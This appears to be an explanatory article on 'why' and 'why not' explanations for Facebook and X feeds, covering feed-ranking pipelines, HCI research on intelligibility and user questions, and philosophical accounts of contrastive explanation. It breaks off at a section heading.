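# "Why" and "why not" explanations for social media feeds and recommender systems

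## What does it mean to ask a feed "why" and "why not"?

A recommender system is software that picks or ranks items by predicting which ones a person will want. Shops, film sites and music services use them, and so do social media platforms, where they produce a feed, the ranked stream of posts or videos shown to a user. Since about 2000, researchers have studied how to explain the output of these systems to users.

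Ruth opens Facebook after work, and the top post in her feed is a video of a man restoring an old axe, from an account she has never heard of. Her friend Daniel told her at lunch that he had posted photos of his new baby, but she can't find them. She wonders why the video appeared and why Daniel's post did not. A why explanation answers the first question by giving the causes of what the system did. The second needs a why-not explanation, which identifies what kept the system from doing something else the user expected. Why-not questions are usually harder to answer, because a post can go missing at many different points on its way to a user's screen.

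### How a platform builds a feed

Platforms build feeds in much the same way. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists moderation first, which removes rule-breaking items from the pool. Next comes candidate generation, in which the platform picks out promising items using a method that takes little computation, because the pool can contain billions of items. Ranking then gives each candidate a score meant to represent the value of showing it to this user in this context.

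Meta, which owns Facebook, describes its own version in *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026. According to Meta, the software first gathers posts from Ruth's friends, the Pages she follows and the groups she has joined, leaving out any that Meta has flagged for breaking its Community Standards. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Other models then predict whether Ruth would comment on each post, share it, hide it, or watch the video in it and for how long. Meta says there are over 100 such models, drawing on thousands of "signals". A signal might be how often Ruth interacts with Daniel's posts, or how many likes this one has. The system combines the predictions into a relevance score for each post, sorts the posts by score, and adjusts the order so that Ruth doesn't get a long run of posts from one group. It also demotes posts it predicts to be problematic, lowering their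 rank or reach without removing them.

Ruth doesn't follow the man with the axe, so his video came from a separate system, not from the posts gathered from her connections. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, this system draws on a portion of Facebook's public content and predicts Ruth's interest from what she has recently followed, liked or engaged with. The feed mixes in these recommendations after ranking the posts from friends, then adds advertisements. A true answer to "why did this appear?" therefore has to start by identifying the system that put the item there.

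For the scoring step itself, the most explicit public account comes from X, formerly Twitter, which released code for its For You feed in May 2026. A neural network predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking a post, replying to it, lingering on it, muting its author and reporting it. A weighted sum turns these into one number:

score = Σ *wᵢ* × P(*actionᵢ*)

Here P(*actionᵢ*) is the predicted probability that the user takes action *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight X gives that action. The weights are positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocks, mutes and reports.

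Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like has weight 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. The network predicts a 10% chance that Ruth will like the axe video, a 4% chance that she will reply to it and a 0.1% chance that she will report it, so the video scores 0.10 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.45. Daniel's post gets a 30% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report, so it scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The video ranks higher, although Ruth is three times as likely to like Daniel's post. A true explanation has to mention replies and how heavily the platform counts them, and "We thought you would like this more" would be false.

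### Where a post can drop out

The steps differ somewhat between Facebook and X, but together they cover most of what could have happened to Daniel's post. Each step leads to a different true answer to Ruth's question.

| Step | What can happen there | A true answer to "why not?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering posts (Facebook) | The post never enters the pool | "Daniel shared it with a list that leaves you out," or "Facebook flagged it for breaking a rule" |
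| Filters before scoring (X) | A fixed rule removes the post | "You muted a word that appears in it," or "It is too old" |
| First cut (Facebook) | The lightweight model leaves it outside the top 500 or so | "A quick estimate put about 500 other posts ahead of it" |
| Demotion (Facebook) | The system lowers its reach | "A model predicted that the bath photograph contains nudity" |
| Scoring and ranking (both) | The post scores low | "It is in your feed, far below where you stopped scrolling" |
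| Adjusting the mix (both) | The system spaces out similar posts or lowers repeated authors | "You had just seen two other posts by Daniel" |
| Final filter (X) | A check removes a post that had already won a place | "A spam check took it out at the end" |

Who is responsible differs from answer to answer. Ruth did the muting, Daniel chose the audience, and the platform wrote the rule about nudity. If the post lost on score, there may be nothing wrong with it. X's network scores each post independently of the other candidates, so Daniel's photographs would have earned the same 0.40 on a quiet day and might have ranked first. They lost because other posts scored higher, and an explanation that lists only facts about Daniel's post would miss that.

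The reasons also differ in how easy they are to state. A filter tests a condition, and that condition is the reason. The reason for a score is harder to state. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from its system, so the network learns relevance from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. The code has no rule saying that close friends come first, which an explanation could cite. Demotions are hard to explain for a different reason. Meta deliberately publishes less about the signals it uses to spot problematic posts, to keep people from gaming them.

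An explanation of why a post is missing can be correct and still mislead Ruth about what would bring the post back, because a post that fails at an early step never reaches the later ones. If Ruth's muted word removed Daniel's post, "you muted that word" is true, but unmuting the word might not bring the post back, because it might then score too low to be seen.

### Intelligibility, and the two gulfs

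Ruth is missing what researchers in human-computer interaction call intelligibility, which is how far a system lets its users see what it knows and what it does with that knowledge. The definition goes back to *Intelligibility and Accountability*, a 2001 essay by Bellotti and Edwards on context-aware systems, meaning software that senses a person's situation, such as place, time or activity, and acts on it without being told to. The essay held that such systems must be able to tell their users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing ..."

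Their case rests on examples from homes and offices, not on an experiment, and it doesn't cover feeds. The simplest example is a thermostat that displays the temperature it is set to maintain. If the room is sweltering and the display shows a sensible setting, the owner can work out that the air conditioner has broken. Without the display, the machine may run just as well, but the owner can't tell a fault from a bad setting. Ruth similarly can't tell whether the feed is wrong about what she wants to see, whether she once pressed "mute" and forgot, or whether Daniel left her off a list.

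According to the essay, this matters more as systems act on people's behalf, because sensors can't detect much of what determines the right action. For example, Facebook has no record of Ruth's promise at lunch to look at the photographs. Bellotti and Edwards concluded that systems should defer to people on such things, and that people can only take over if they understand what the system is doing and why. They turned this into four design principles: inform users of what the system can do and how it currently interprets the situation, give feedback, disclose who is involved and what they are doing, and leave the user in control.

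They also had an engineering worry that applies fairly well to feeds. Designers at the time wanted to separate the application a person uses from the components that do the sensing and inferring, but an application built that way has no access to the reasons for its own behavior. X's design is divided similarly, with one service that assembles the feed and returns the ranked posts. An app that receives only the selected posts has no information about Daniel's.

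Intelligibility covers more than looking backwards, and a distinction from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who wrote about it in the 1980s, helps to sort the questions people have. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what a system did and a person's ability to make sense of it. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants and knowing how to get the system to do it. "Why did this video appear?" and "why did Daniel's post not appear?" belong to evaluation. "How do I get Daniel's posts to the top?" and "what will happen if I hide this video?" belong to execution. (These are four of the intelligibility questions, the kinds of question users ask about a system.)

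These kinds of question overlap. Someone who asks why a post is missing usually wants it back, so a why-not question often implies a how-to question. Facebook's controls may not help with that. Meta lets users press "Show more" on a post, which temporarily raises the score of that post and others like it, but Ruth can't press a button on a post she never received. She could add Daniel to her Favorites, which moves his posts up, or switch to the view that lists posts by time. Unless she knows why the post is missing, though, she can only guess whether either would work, because neither would restore a post that Meta had removed for breaking a rule.

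### Earlier systems that answered

Software that answers such questions is older than social media. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It worked through several hundred if-then rules and asked the physician for facts as it needed them. The physician could respond to a question by typing WHY, and MYCIN would print the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. MYCIN could also answer why-not questions. When a physician asked why it had not considered a certain organism, it looked for a rule that could have led to that organism and reported which condition had failed.

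This was possible because the program reasoned with rules that people had written. But a rule didn't always explain enough. MYCIN could display its rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, but nothing in the program recorded that the drug stains growing teeth. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's successors, emphasized this gap. In their survey *Explainable Recommendation*, Zhang and Chen (2020) credit him with showing that explaining a prediction takes far more knowledge than making a correct one.

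The Whyline, which Andrew Ko and Brad Myers of Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2004, let programmers ask both questions while debugging in Alice, a language for making animated 3D scenes. When a character failed to move, the programmer opened a menu of "why did" and "why didn't" questions about what had just happened on screen, picked one, and got a diagram of the program events that had caused or prevented the result. In a small user test, the Whyline cut debugging time by nearly a factor of eight, and people completed 40% more tasks. They were fixing programs they could open and edit, so their situation was very different from Ruth's.

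Two years later Myers, Ko and two colleagues applied the idea to ordinary desktop software. Their framework, Crystal, ran in a text editor, where automatic features such as spelling correction can change text without the writer seeing why. The user could point at a word and get a list of questions about it. More unusually, the user could point at a blank space and ask why something wasn't there. A feed leaves no gap where Daniel's photographs would have been, so the user has nothing to point at.

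All three systems could trace an outcome back through steps that a person can read. Early recommenders kept some of this ability. Zhang and Chen point out that a system that matches people with similar tastes can offer "users similar to you loved this item," which is a rough but fair account of its method. The methods that the field adopted from the late 2000s describe users and items by numerical factors learned from ratings. These factors have no obvious meaning, and few people would accept "it got a higher score" as a reason. The feeds of 2026 combine filters that a MYCIN user would recognize with a scoring step that nobody can read as a list of rules.

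### What an explanation is for

If Facebook did answer Ruth, whether the answer was good would depend on its aim. People who build explanations have had at least three different aims.

Understanding means Ruth gains a better mental model: more accurate beliefs about how the feed works, which she can use to predict what it will do. Trust means she becomes more willing to rely on it. Persuasion means she watches the video. Zhang and Chen list transparency, trustworthiness and persuasiveness among the benefits of explanation, along with user satisfaction and helping people choose well. These effects often occur together, but an explanation can produce one without the others.

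An explanation can be persuasive without being true. "Popular with people like you" may get Ruth to press play whether or not popularity affected the ranking. The risk is greatest when one program makes the recommendation and another writes a reason afterwards, which Zhang and Chen compare to people deciding first and then looking for a justification. Such an explanation may lack faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what actually drove the output. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney found a related problem in 2005 with a book recommender. They had people rate books from the explanation alone and then again after looking at the book. A chart of how similar readers had rated the book led people to overrate it, so the chart was persuasive but unhelpful for choosing a book.

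Understanding and trust can also conflict, because an honest explanation may reduce trust. In August 2026, X released the code that affects a post's visibility, along with a tool that shows people any labels on their account or posts that might limit their reach. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X wanted people to be able to find out why a post is in their feed, whether the ranking treats them fairly and whether anything is holding back their own posts. An author who finds a label limiting their reach understands the system better but may well trust it less, which is the right response if the label is a mistake. A rise in trust alone is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has worked, since it might reflect a fair system that people now understand or a reassuring sentence with little substance.

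## What do people ask about an intelligent system, and when?

Ruth has two questions about her feed, but people ask many other things about software that makes decisions for them. Designers of explanations need to know which questions are common and what prompts them, because each kind calls for different information and no screen has room for all of it. Much of the evidence dates from 2009 and concerns context-aware applications, not feeds. Researchers have since applied the categories from that work to many other systems.

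### Twelve kinds of question

The list began with five types: what, why, why not, what if and how to. Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami set them out in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), a paper better known for its experiment on whether answers improve understanding and trust. Later that year, for *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, Lim and Dey let people write their own questions about such systems. They added seven types to cover these questions, and those types are the last seven rows of the table.

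| Type | What the user wants to know | An example from Ruth's feed |
|---|---|---|
| What | What did the system do? | "Did my feed just reload and change the order?" |
| Why | Why did it do that? | "Why am I seeing a man restoring an axe?" |
| Why not | Why didn't it do something else? | "Why aren't Daniel's photos here?" |
| What if | What would it do in other circumstances? | "What will happen if I hide this video?" |
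| How to | How can I get a particular result? | "How do I get Daniel's posts to the top?" |
| Input | What information does it use? | "Does Facebook record which posts I slow down for?" |
| Output | What can it produce? | "Does it also choose which comments I see first?" |
| How | How does it work in general? | "How does Facebook decide on the order?" |
| What else | What other results were possible? | "What else could have gone in the top slot?" |
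| Certainty | How sure is it? | "How confident is the prediction that I like axes?" |
| Control | What can I change or override? | "Can I turn off posts from strangers?" |
| Situation | What is going on in the world behind the output? | "Has Daniel posted the photos yet?" |

"How" and "how to" questions look alike but need different answers. A "how" question needs a description of the general method, such as Meta's account of gathering, predicting and sorting, while a "how to" question needs steps to follow. Situation questions aren't about the software. Ruth may only want to know whether the photos are up, and a text from Daniel would answer that.

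*Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) later restated several of the types for machine learning in general. There, a certainty answer gives the system's confidence in its output, so that the user can judge how far to trust it and whether to consider an alternative. Feeds have numbers of this kind, such as the 10% chance, in the invented example, that Ruth would like the axe video. She might be surprised that a post can rank first with a prediction that low.

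The same paper warns against taking questions literally. Someone who asks why may want to know only which inputs the system used. Ruth might be satisfied to learn that Facebook has a record of her watching a woodworking video last week, without hearing how much it counted. People also look for the same information in different ways. To find out how a mobile app would behave in a new situation, some users asked a what-if question, while others put the app in that situation and then read its why explanation. Ruth could experiment in a similar way by hiding the axe video and seeing what happens.

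### What people asked in 2009

Lim and Dey gave 250 people scenarios from four context-aware applications and asked them to write down, in their own words, what they would want to know. They then coded the questions by type. Participants asked for some kind of information in 72.5% of their answers. Why questions accounted for 19.0%, how questions for 13.4%, control for 10.0%, why-not questions for 8.2% and what-if questions for only 0.5%.

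Why-not questions became more common when the application had behaved inappropriately and when it served one of the user's goals. Both make sense, because people can only ask why something didn't happen if they have that thing in mind. Bad behavior makes people think of the right behavior, and a person with a goal already knows what they were hoping for. Ruth opened Facebook after Daniel had told her about his photos. If she had only wanted to kill ten minutes, she probably wouldn't have noticed that they were missing. So the 8.2% partly reflects the mix of scenarios that Lim and Dey chose, and a set with more failures would presumably have produced a higher figure. A designer who relies on the average might build answers to "why" first and leave "why not" for later, even for situations where why-not questions are more common.

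The very small number of what-if questions is harder to interpret. People may not care how a system would behave in other circumstances, or it may not occur to them that software could answer such a question, because so little of it does. We can't tell which from what people wrote in a blank box.

Lim and Dey's second experiment, with 610 participants, 12 conditions and 54 scenarios, helps a little because the researchers offered people particular types of question. Offering a type of question raised demand for it. That suggests the blank box had failed to capture some real interest, though accepting an offer also takes little effort, especially for someone who is only imagining using the application.

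People had often asked for why answers, but participants' satisfaction with the application was slightly lower with these answers than with no explanation, by 0.36 points on a 7-point scale.

Lim and Dey called this a "valley of expectation." The idea is that a little information raises people's expectations without satisfying them, so satisfaction drops and should recover only as the explanation gets fuller. Suppose Facebook tells Ruth that the axe video appeared because she watched one like it. She may now expect the feed to take account of her having watched that one only because her brother sent it, and be annoyed that it doesn't. This is plausible, but a drop in satisfaction isn't evidence that fuller explanations would reverse it. An explanation may also simply show people how crude an application is, in which case they are right to like it less.

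(Anyone who reuses the paper's materials should check them first. Its table of sample answers seems to have the ones for "how" and "why not" the wrong way round. A slip in the printed table would be harmless. If participants saw the answers that way, though, the results for the two types would be swapped as well.)

### What Facebook users want explained

The evidence for feeds is more limited. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who used Facebook for at least two hours a day. All were between 18 and 40, and most were students. The authors consulted their web sources in November 2022, so the interviews probably describe Facebook as it was around then.

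Participants mainly wanted explanations for unfamiliar content. They could usually work out why Facebook was showing them a product they had looked for on Facebook, but not why it showed them posts on topics they had never searched for. One participant, who had watched a single mildly sexual video, was uncomfortable that Facebook kept showing more and wanted it to explain why.

Their other big worry was personal data. Some had seen advertisements for things they had looked up elsewhere or only talked about, and one wondered how Facebook could show "what I am thinking in my mind." In Lim and Dey's terms these are input questions, but people asked them to find out whether Facebook was tracking them or stealing from them, not to learn how the system worked. Some had already settled on an answer. One said that most phone apps sell user data to Facebook. This is a folk theory, an informal belief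 about how an algorithm works that circulates among its users. An explanation such as "you watched similar videos" would neither confirm nor correct it.

The participants wanted explanations to be short and free of technical language. One made up a model explanation, in which Facebook recommends a group because the user already belongs to a similar one with eight of the same members. Some wanted explanations only on request, because they found the home page crowded enough already. They also wanted to be able to act on what they learned, such as by turning off a kind of recommendation. These preferences fit fairly well with the 2009 results, in which questions about why and about control were both common.

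Why-not questions hardly come up, perhaps because of how the interviews worked. Haque and colleagues asked about content that Facebook suggests, and they used labels from shops and film sites, such as "frequently watched movies," to introduce the idea of an explanation. This was unlikely to prompt questions about a post that never appeared. Even so, one participant complained that the same advertisements kept appearing and pushed important posts out of sight, which is similar to Ruth's complaint about Daniel.

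The interviews have two other limitations for feed designers. Many of the examples were advertisements, which Facebook adds to the feed separately, so a good answer about an ad may not help with a friend's post. Participants also had to imagine how explanations would affect their use of Facebook. Several expected to trust Facebook more, while others said they couldn't tell until they had seen such a system. Lim and Dey's 0.36-point drop is a reason to share the second group's uncertainty.

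Haque and colleagues suggest letting users mark a recommendation as familiar or unfamiliar and then offering an explanation. That would work for the axe video, but not for Daniel's missing photos.

### A question bank for designers

By 2020, developers could download free tools for explaining the output of machine-learning models, but it wasn't clear that the explanations answered users' questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) looked into this at IBM in *Questioning the AI*. They created the XAI (explainable AI) question bank, a list of typical user questions, sorted into categories, that a design team can go through for its own product.

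To build the first version, they surveyed existing methods of explanation and matched each one to the questions it could answer, taking "how," "why," "why not" and "what if" from Lim and Dey. They found two more types this way. "How to be that" questions are about what change, usually the smallest, would produce a different result, such as "What is the least I'd have to do for Daniel's posts to beat the axe videos?" "How to still be this" questions are about how much could change without changing the result, such as "How many woodworking videos can I watch before my feed fills up with them?" They also included questions about the system's input, output and performance (its accuracy and reliability), which brought the total to nine types.

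Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists, nearly all of whom worked on different products. The interviewees first listed questions their users asked, then went through cards showing the bank's categories and, if there was time, ranked them by priority. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the bank. Another 22 made sense only for one product. The remaining 24 led to new entries, including how the system will change over time, what a technical term means and what other people's experience with the system has been.

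The card for "why" and "why not" often ranked first, and users of every product had asked such questions. "What if" and related questions ranked low and made up only three of the 170 user questions, which is consistent with the 0.5% in 2009. Performance also tended to rank near the bottom. The designers doubted that an accuracy figure would mean much to ordinary users or change what they did.

The interviews are decent evidence that people want individual decisions explained, but they can't show whether "why" or "why not" matters more, because the researchers put both questions on one card to save time. The evidence is also secondhand, since the interviewees were describing their users. The products were mostly for serious work, such as medical decisions and supply chains, where people have more reason to ask for explanations than they do when scrolling through videos.

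In the interviews, questions about training data and about what the system can produce tended to come early, when people were deciding whether and how to use it. In daily use, people asked about a particular result, usually after a surprise, when "all of a sudden, here's this thing" the user wasn't expecting, as one designer put it. Often they asked because the reason would determine what they did next. Users of a supply-chain tool wanted to know why it predicted a late delivery because they could do nothing about a storm but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Ruth is in a similar position because she can unmute a word but can't add herself to Daniel's list.

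Several designers also reported that the available tools could answer "why" but not "why not." One worked on software that predicts which clothes will sell. LIME, a popular explanation tool, could show that the software predicted poor sales for a pair of jeans because it was boot cut. The designer's next question was "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?", which LIME's fixed explanation could not answer. Liao and colleagues point out that the alternative a user has in mind is often not available to the model, so they suggest interactive explanations that let the user name it.

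### Trying the bank on users

Designers had supplied the bank's questions, so other researchers checked them against what people want to know when they use such systems or are affected by their decisions. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud for about 25 minutes each while they searched museum collections with an AI image tool. The researchers didn't prompt them to ask for explanations. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* added 11 questions to the bank, which by then had 49.

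At least two of the added questions apply directly to feeds. One is about the logic of the initial output, which the system shows before the user has done anything. Participants were confused when the tool acted without their input, as a feed does every time someone opens it. The other is whether the system learns from the individual user's behavior. The art historians also often asked who had made the tool.

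In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) applied the bank to a public website that predicts a patient's chance of having a baby through in vitro fertilization. They analyzed 31 comments that 22 patients had left on the site. Apart from display problems, the most common theme was why the tool ignores something the patient thinks matters, which the bank didn't cover. One patient with severe endometriosis noticed that the form never asked about it, and took this to mean that her real chances were lower than the prediction. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it wasn't a significant predictor of live births. The website doesn't tell patients this.

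This is a why-not question about an input, whereas Ruth's is about an outcome. People have plenty of reason to ask it about feeds. Ruth might want to know why her feed doesn't take into account that she and Daniel were at school together. Most explanation methods describe the inputs a model uses, so they can't answer questions about one it lacks.

People also ask why an organization wants to use a system. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, recruited 24 people in Austria who knew little about AI, including job-seekers, employment counselors, retirees and care workers. Each considered one of two systems: an algorithm that predicts a job-seeker's chances of finding work, or a wristband that detects falls. They could question a researcher about it for half an hour before they had to vote on whether to adopt it. Eighteen of their questions were about the intention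 behind the system. Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions, while those who saw low risks asked how the system worked. The Facebook users who suspected theft seem to belong with the first group, and an explanation of ranking signals probably wouldn't satisfy them.

*SimXAI* (2026), a study of chatbots that explain a model's predictions, still takes its test questions from several categories in Liao and colleagues' question bank. Using the categories doesn't test them, however, and they aren't easy to apply. Sipos and colleagues had trouble separating "How does the system make predictions?" from "What is the system's overall logic?", and often matched both to the same remark.

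Newer schemes have similar problems. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider, 2026) classifies each need in four ways, because a complaint such as "Why was the offline mode removed after the latest update?" concerns a feature, a change and a moment in time. In a trial of the first version, two raters agreed on about three-quarters of the labels, but they agreed on all four for only 35 of 104 reviews. Lim and Dey used a different scheme, but their percentages also depend on judgments about what people meant, so the gap between 10.0% for control questions and 8.2% for why-not questions is weak evidence of a real difference.

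Two of these studies again show that what people ask depends heavily on whether they see a list. Schmude and colleagues withheld the question bank for the first 15 minutes and provided it for the second 15. Most questions about data, and many about the system's technical workings, came only after participants received it. In a survey by Sivaprasad and colleagues, only one participant brought up accuracy unprompted, but 8 of 11 chose performance or data from a list of things they might want explained. None asked about the model's reasoning until it appeared on the list, and then six chose it.

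Sivaprasad and colleagues think that lay people have these concerns but struggle to put them into technical terms, which is probably part of the explanation. Reading a list of questions can also raise new ones. Schmude and colleagues recorded fourteen questions about what machine-learning concepts meant, which participants asked after reading the question bank. One person was puzzled by the idea that data could "train" a system. So a menu of questions on a feed would get more use than a blank box, but its designers couldn't assume that users already had every question they clicked on.

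Getting answers didn't always make people feel better informed, either. Six of the 24 participants rated their own understanding lower at the end than at the start, and one said the conversation had shown them how little they understood. This drop is a bit like the first half of Lim and Dey's valley, though in understanding rather than satisfaction. It may even be a good sign if those people had been overconfident before.

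### Do people want explanations at all?

An obvious objection is that people seldom want explanations in everyday life. *Are Explanations Always Important?* (Bunt, Lount and Lauzon, 2012) provides the best-known evidence, from a study of systems that people already used and whose mistakes matter little. Interviews with 21 people showed that users could often make sense of such systems without an explanation, and that reading one seemed not worth the effort. Then 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

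That is far from 72.5%, and the difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Lim and Dey's participants were given a scenario and asked what they would like to know, while Bunt and colleagues' participants were using software for their own purposes. Surveys that ask people to think of questions produce many. In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste and colleagues (2024) asked 84 people for their questions and confusions about the last three programs they had used, and identified 315 needs for explanation, more than one per program. The diary is a better guide to how often people want an explanation in ordinary use, though it had only 14 participants.

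A feed is a low-cost system in this sense, at least for any single post. If Ruth doesn't care for the axe video, scrolling past it takes less effort than reading why it is there. Attaching a paragraph of reasons to every post would mostly waste space, and the Facebook users who wanted explanations on request would agree.

A rate of 7% per occasion is compatible with most users wanting an explanation at some point, since people use feeds a great deal. If each occasion carried an independent 7% chance of wanting an explanation, the chance of wanting at least one within ten occasions would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Real occasions aren't independent, because surprises cluster and some people are more curious than others.

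Individual differences do seem to be large. An earlier study by Bunt, McGrenere and Conati, *Understanding the Utility of Rationale in a Mixed-Initiative System for GUI Customization*, compared versions of software that helps people customize a program's menus and buttons, with and without the system's reasons. Many users wanted the reasons and found the software more trustworthy and predictable with them, while others neither wanted nor needed them. *Explanation Interfaces in Intelligent Interactive Systems*, which describes the research of Bunt's group at the University of Manitoba, concludes that the usefulness of explanations depends heavily on the context and the person. Stakes also vary on a feed. Ruth loses only a second to a dull video, but a shop owner whose posts stop reaching customers has good reason to read a long explanation.

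People may also want an explanation without asking for one. Obaidi and colleagues used a collection of app reviews in which 2,185 contained a need for explanation, and 728 of those only implied it, through confusion or surprise. The researchers who assembled the collection deliberately included both kinds, so the ratio doesn't measure how common implied needs are in general. But counting only direct questions will miss some needs.

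Even a diary would miss many why-not questions about a feed. Ruth knows about Daniel's photos only because he mentioned them at lunch. If he hadn't, she would have scrolled through the same feed and had no question to write down.

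## How does a "why not" question differ from a "why" question?

Daniel's remark at lunch gave Ruth something to compare her feed with. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the asker has in mind the foil. For Ruth, the fact is a feed that opens with the axe video, and the foil is a feed with Daniel's photos in it. A why question names the fact and usually leaves the listener to guess the foil, whereas a why-not question names the foil. Whoever answers a why-not question therefore knows what the asker expected, but has to explain why it didn't happen.

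### Fact and foil

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" is the standard example of a question with several possible foils. If the stress is on "apple," the foil is eating some other fruit, and if it is on "eat," the foil is handing the apple back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he ate it but not why he chose the apple. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, concluded that a why question has three parts: a topic (the fact to explain), a contrast class (the set of alternatives), and a relevance relation (the kind of reason the asker wants).

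Even when the foil is clear, a good answer depends on what kind of reason the asker wants. Van Fraassen imagines a father who asks his son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed" sounds impudent if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but it is a good answer if they are rewiring the house. Similarly, "it had the highest score" may be true of the axe video but doesn't help someone who wants to know what Facebook gains by showing it.

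Van Fraassen also pointed out that a why question assumes that its topic is true and that the alternatives are false. When Ruth asks why she is seeing the axe video, this assumption is plainly true because the video is on her screen. But when she asks why Daniel's photos are missing, the system has to check that they exist and are missing from her feed before it looks for a reason. If Daniel hasn't posted them yet, or they are in her feed at position 60, there is no omission to explain, and the right response is to correct her.

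*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) brought these ideas to AI. Miller argues that the explainer can use the foil to infer what the asker doesn't know. His example is software that correctly labels a picture of a crow. The beak, feathers and wings are all reasons for the label, but they don't explain why the software didn't choose "magpie," because magpies have them too. Someone who asks that question needs to know about the magpie's white coloring.

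Miller also sorts foils into several types, drawing on earlier work by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. Ruth might compare a post's position with one it could have had: "Why is Daniel's post fortieth rather than first?" She might compare two posts: "Why did the axe video appear but not Daniel's photos?" Or she might compare two occasions: "Why did I see Daniel's posts last week but not today?" Only the first question has an imaginary foil. For the other two, a system with good records could start by looking up what differed between the two posts or days.

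### The difference condition

A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between the fact and the foil. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, stated the best-known test for one in 1990. His difference condition, which Miller adopts, requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history ..."

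In *Making a Difference*, Lipton illustrates the difference with paresis, a disease that develops from untreated syphilis, though most people with syphilis never get it. If Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't, and only Smith had syphilis, then syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. If both men had syphilis, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain why he fell ill and Jones didn't.

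Suppose comments from friends raise a post's rank, and Ruth's friend Maya commented on the axe video. Her comment helps explain why the video ranked above Daniel's photos only if no friend made a similar comment on the photos. If Maya also commented on the photos to congratulate Daniel, her comments helped both posts and can't explain why one ranked above the other. "Your friend Maya commented on this" would still correctly state a cause of the video's rank.

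Such an answer would pass a weaker test, which Lewis proposes in *Causal Explanation*. He separates plain why questions from contrastive ones, and proposes answering the contrastive kind by citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. Lipton considers the case where Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it wouldn't explain the choice. Maya's comment on the axe video would pass in the same way, however many comments Daniel's photos had.

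Lipton admits that his condition is incomplete. It doesn't settle which difference to cite when there are several, especially when they favor different posts, as is normal on a feed. In the earlier scoring example, which the axe video won by 0.45 to 0.40, likes put Daniel's photos ahead by 0.20, replies put the video ahead by 0.30, and the risk of a report lowered the video's score by 0.05. An answer that mentions only replies leaves out how close the result was and how strongly likes favored Daniel. The condition is also about causes that are present in one case and absent in the other. Both posts have some chance of a reply, so the condition has to be extended somewhat to cover differences in amount.

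Even so, a specific foil makes an explanation far more manageable. Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many things that also make the car run, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally leaves them out. The foil lets the explainer skip everything the two cases share, even if the asker doesn't know what that is.

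### Does every why question have a foil?

Van Fraassen thought that every "why" question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another, and Miller reports that social scientists generally agree. The argument rests largely on examples like Adam's apple. In another, from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading an honest life.

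These examples show that some questions are ambiguous until the asker supplies a foil, but Gijsbers (2018) points out in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* that they can't prove all questions are. He reviews several objections, including Temple's that "why P rather than Q?" simply means "why P and not Q?" On that view, we explain P and the absence of Q separately, and need no special kind of explanation.

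Lipton replied that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. He once went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Carroll, another critic, insisted that the preference does explain why he saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe and offers a counterexample. A man stabbing his own hand says that putting it in a fire would hurt more. This explains why he chose the knife over the fire, but nobody would accept that it explains the stabbing.

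Feeds give explanations that answer one "why not" question but not another. For example, "You watch more restoration videos than cooking videos" may explain why Ruth got an axe restoration video rather than a cake video, but not why she got a stranger's video when she was looking for a friend's photos.

Lipton's reply does not answer another objection. Hitchcock treats the foil as a background assumption, so the question becomes why, given that Lipton saw one of the two plays, he saw *Jumpers*. The foil then limits what we have to explain, but it is not part of every explanation. Humphreys and Markwick argue that people can also ask why something happened without having an alternative in mind. Gijsbers agrees, but thinks people do this only when they want to know everything that made a difference, which is rare in ordinary life.

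His own solution is that a contrastive explanation is part of a complete one, which nobody ever gives. This seems right, and it makes the general claim less important for design. Ruth may have no foil in mind when she asks why she is seeing the axe video. But any answer short enough to fit on her phone will explain only some contrasts, so the designer has chosen a foil for her, perhaps without noticing. Asking a why-not question lets her choose the foil herself.

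### Four answers from one small rule

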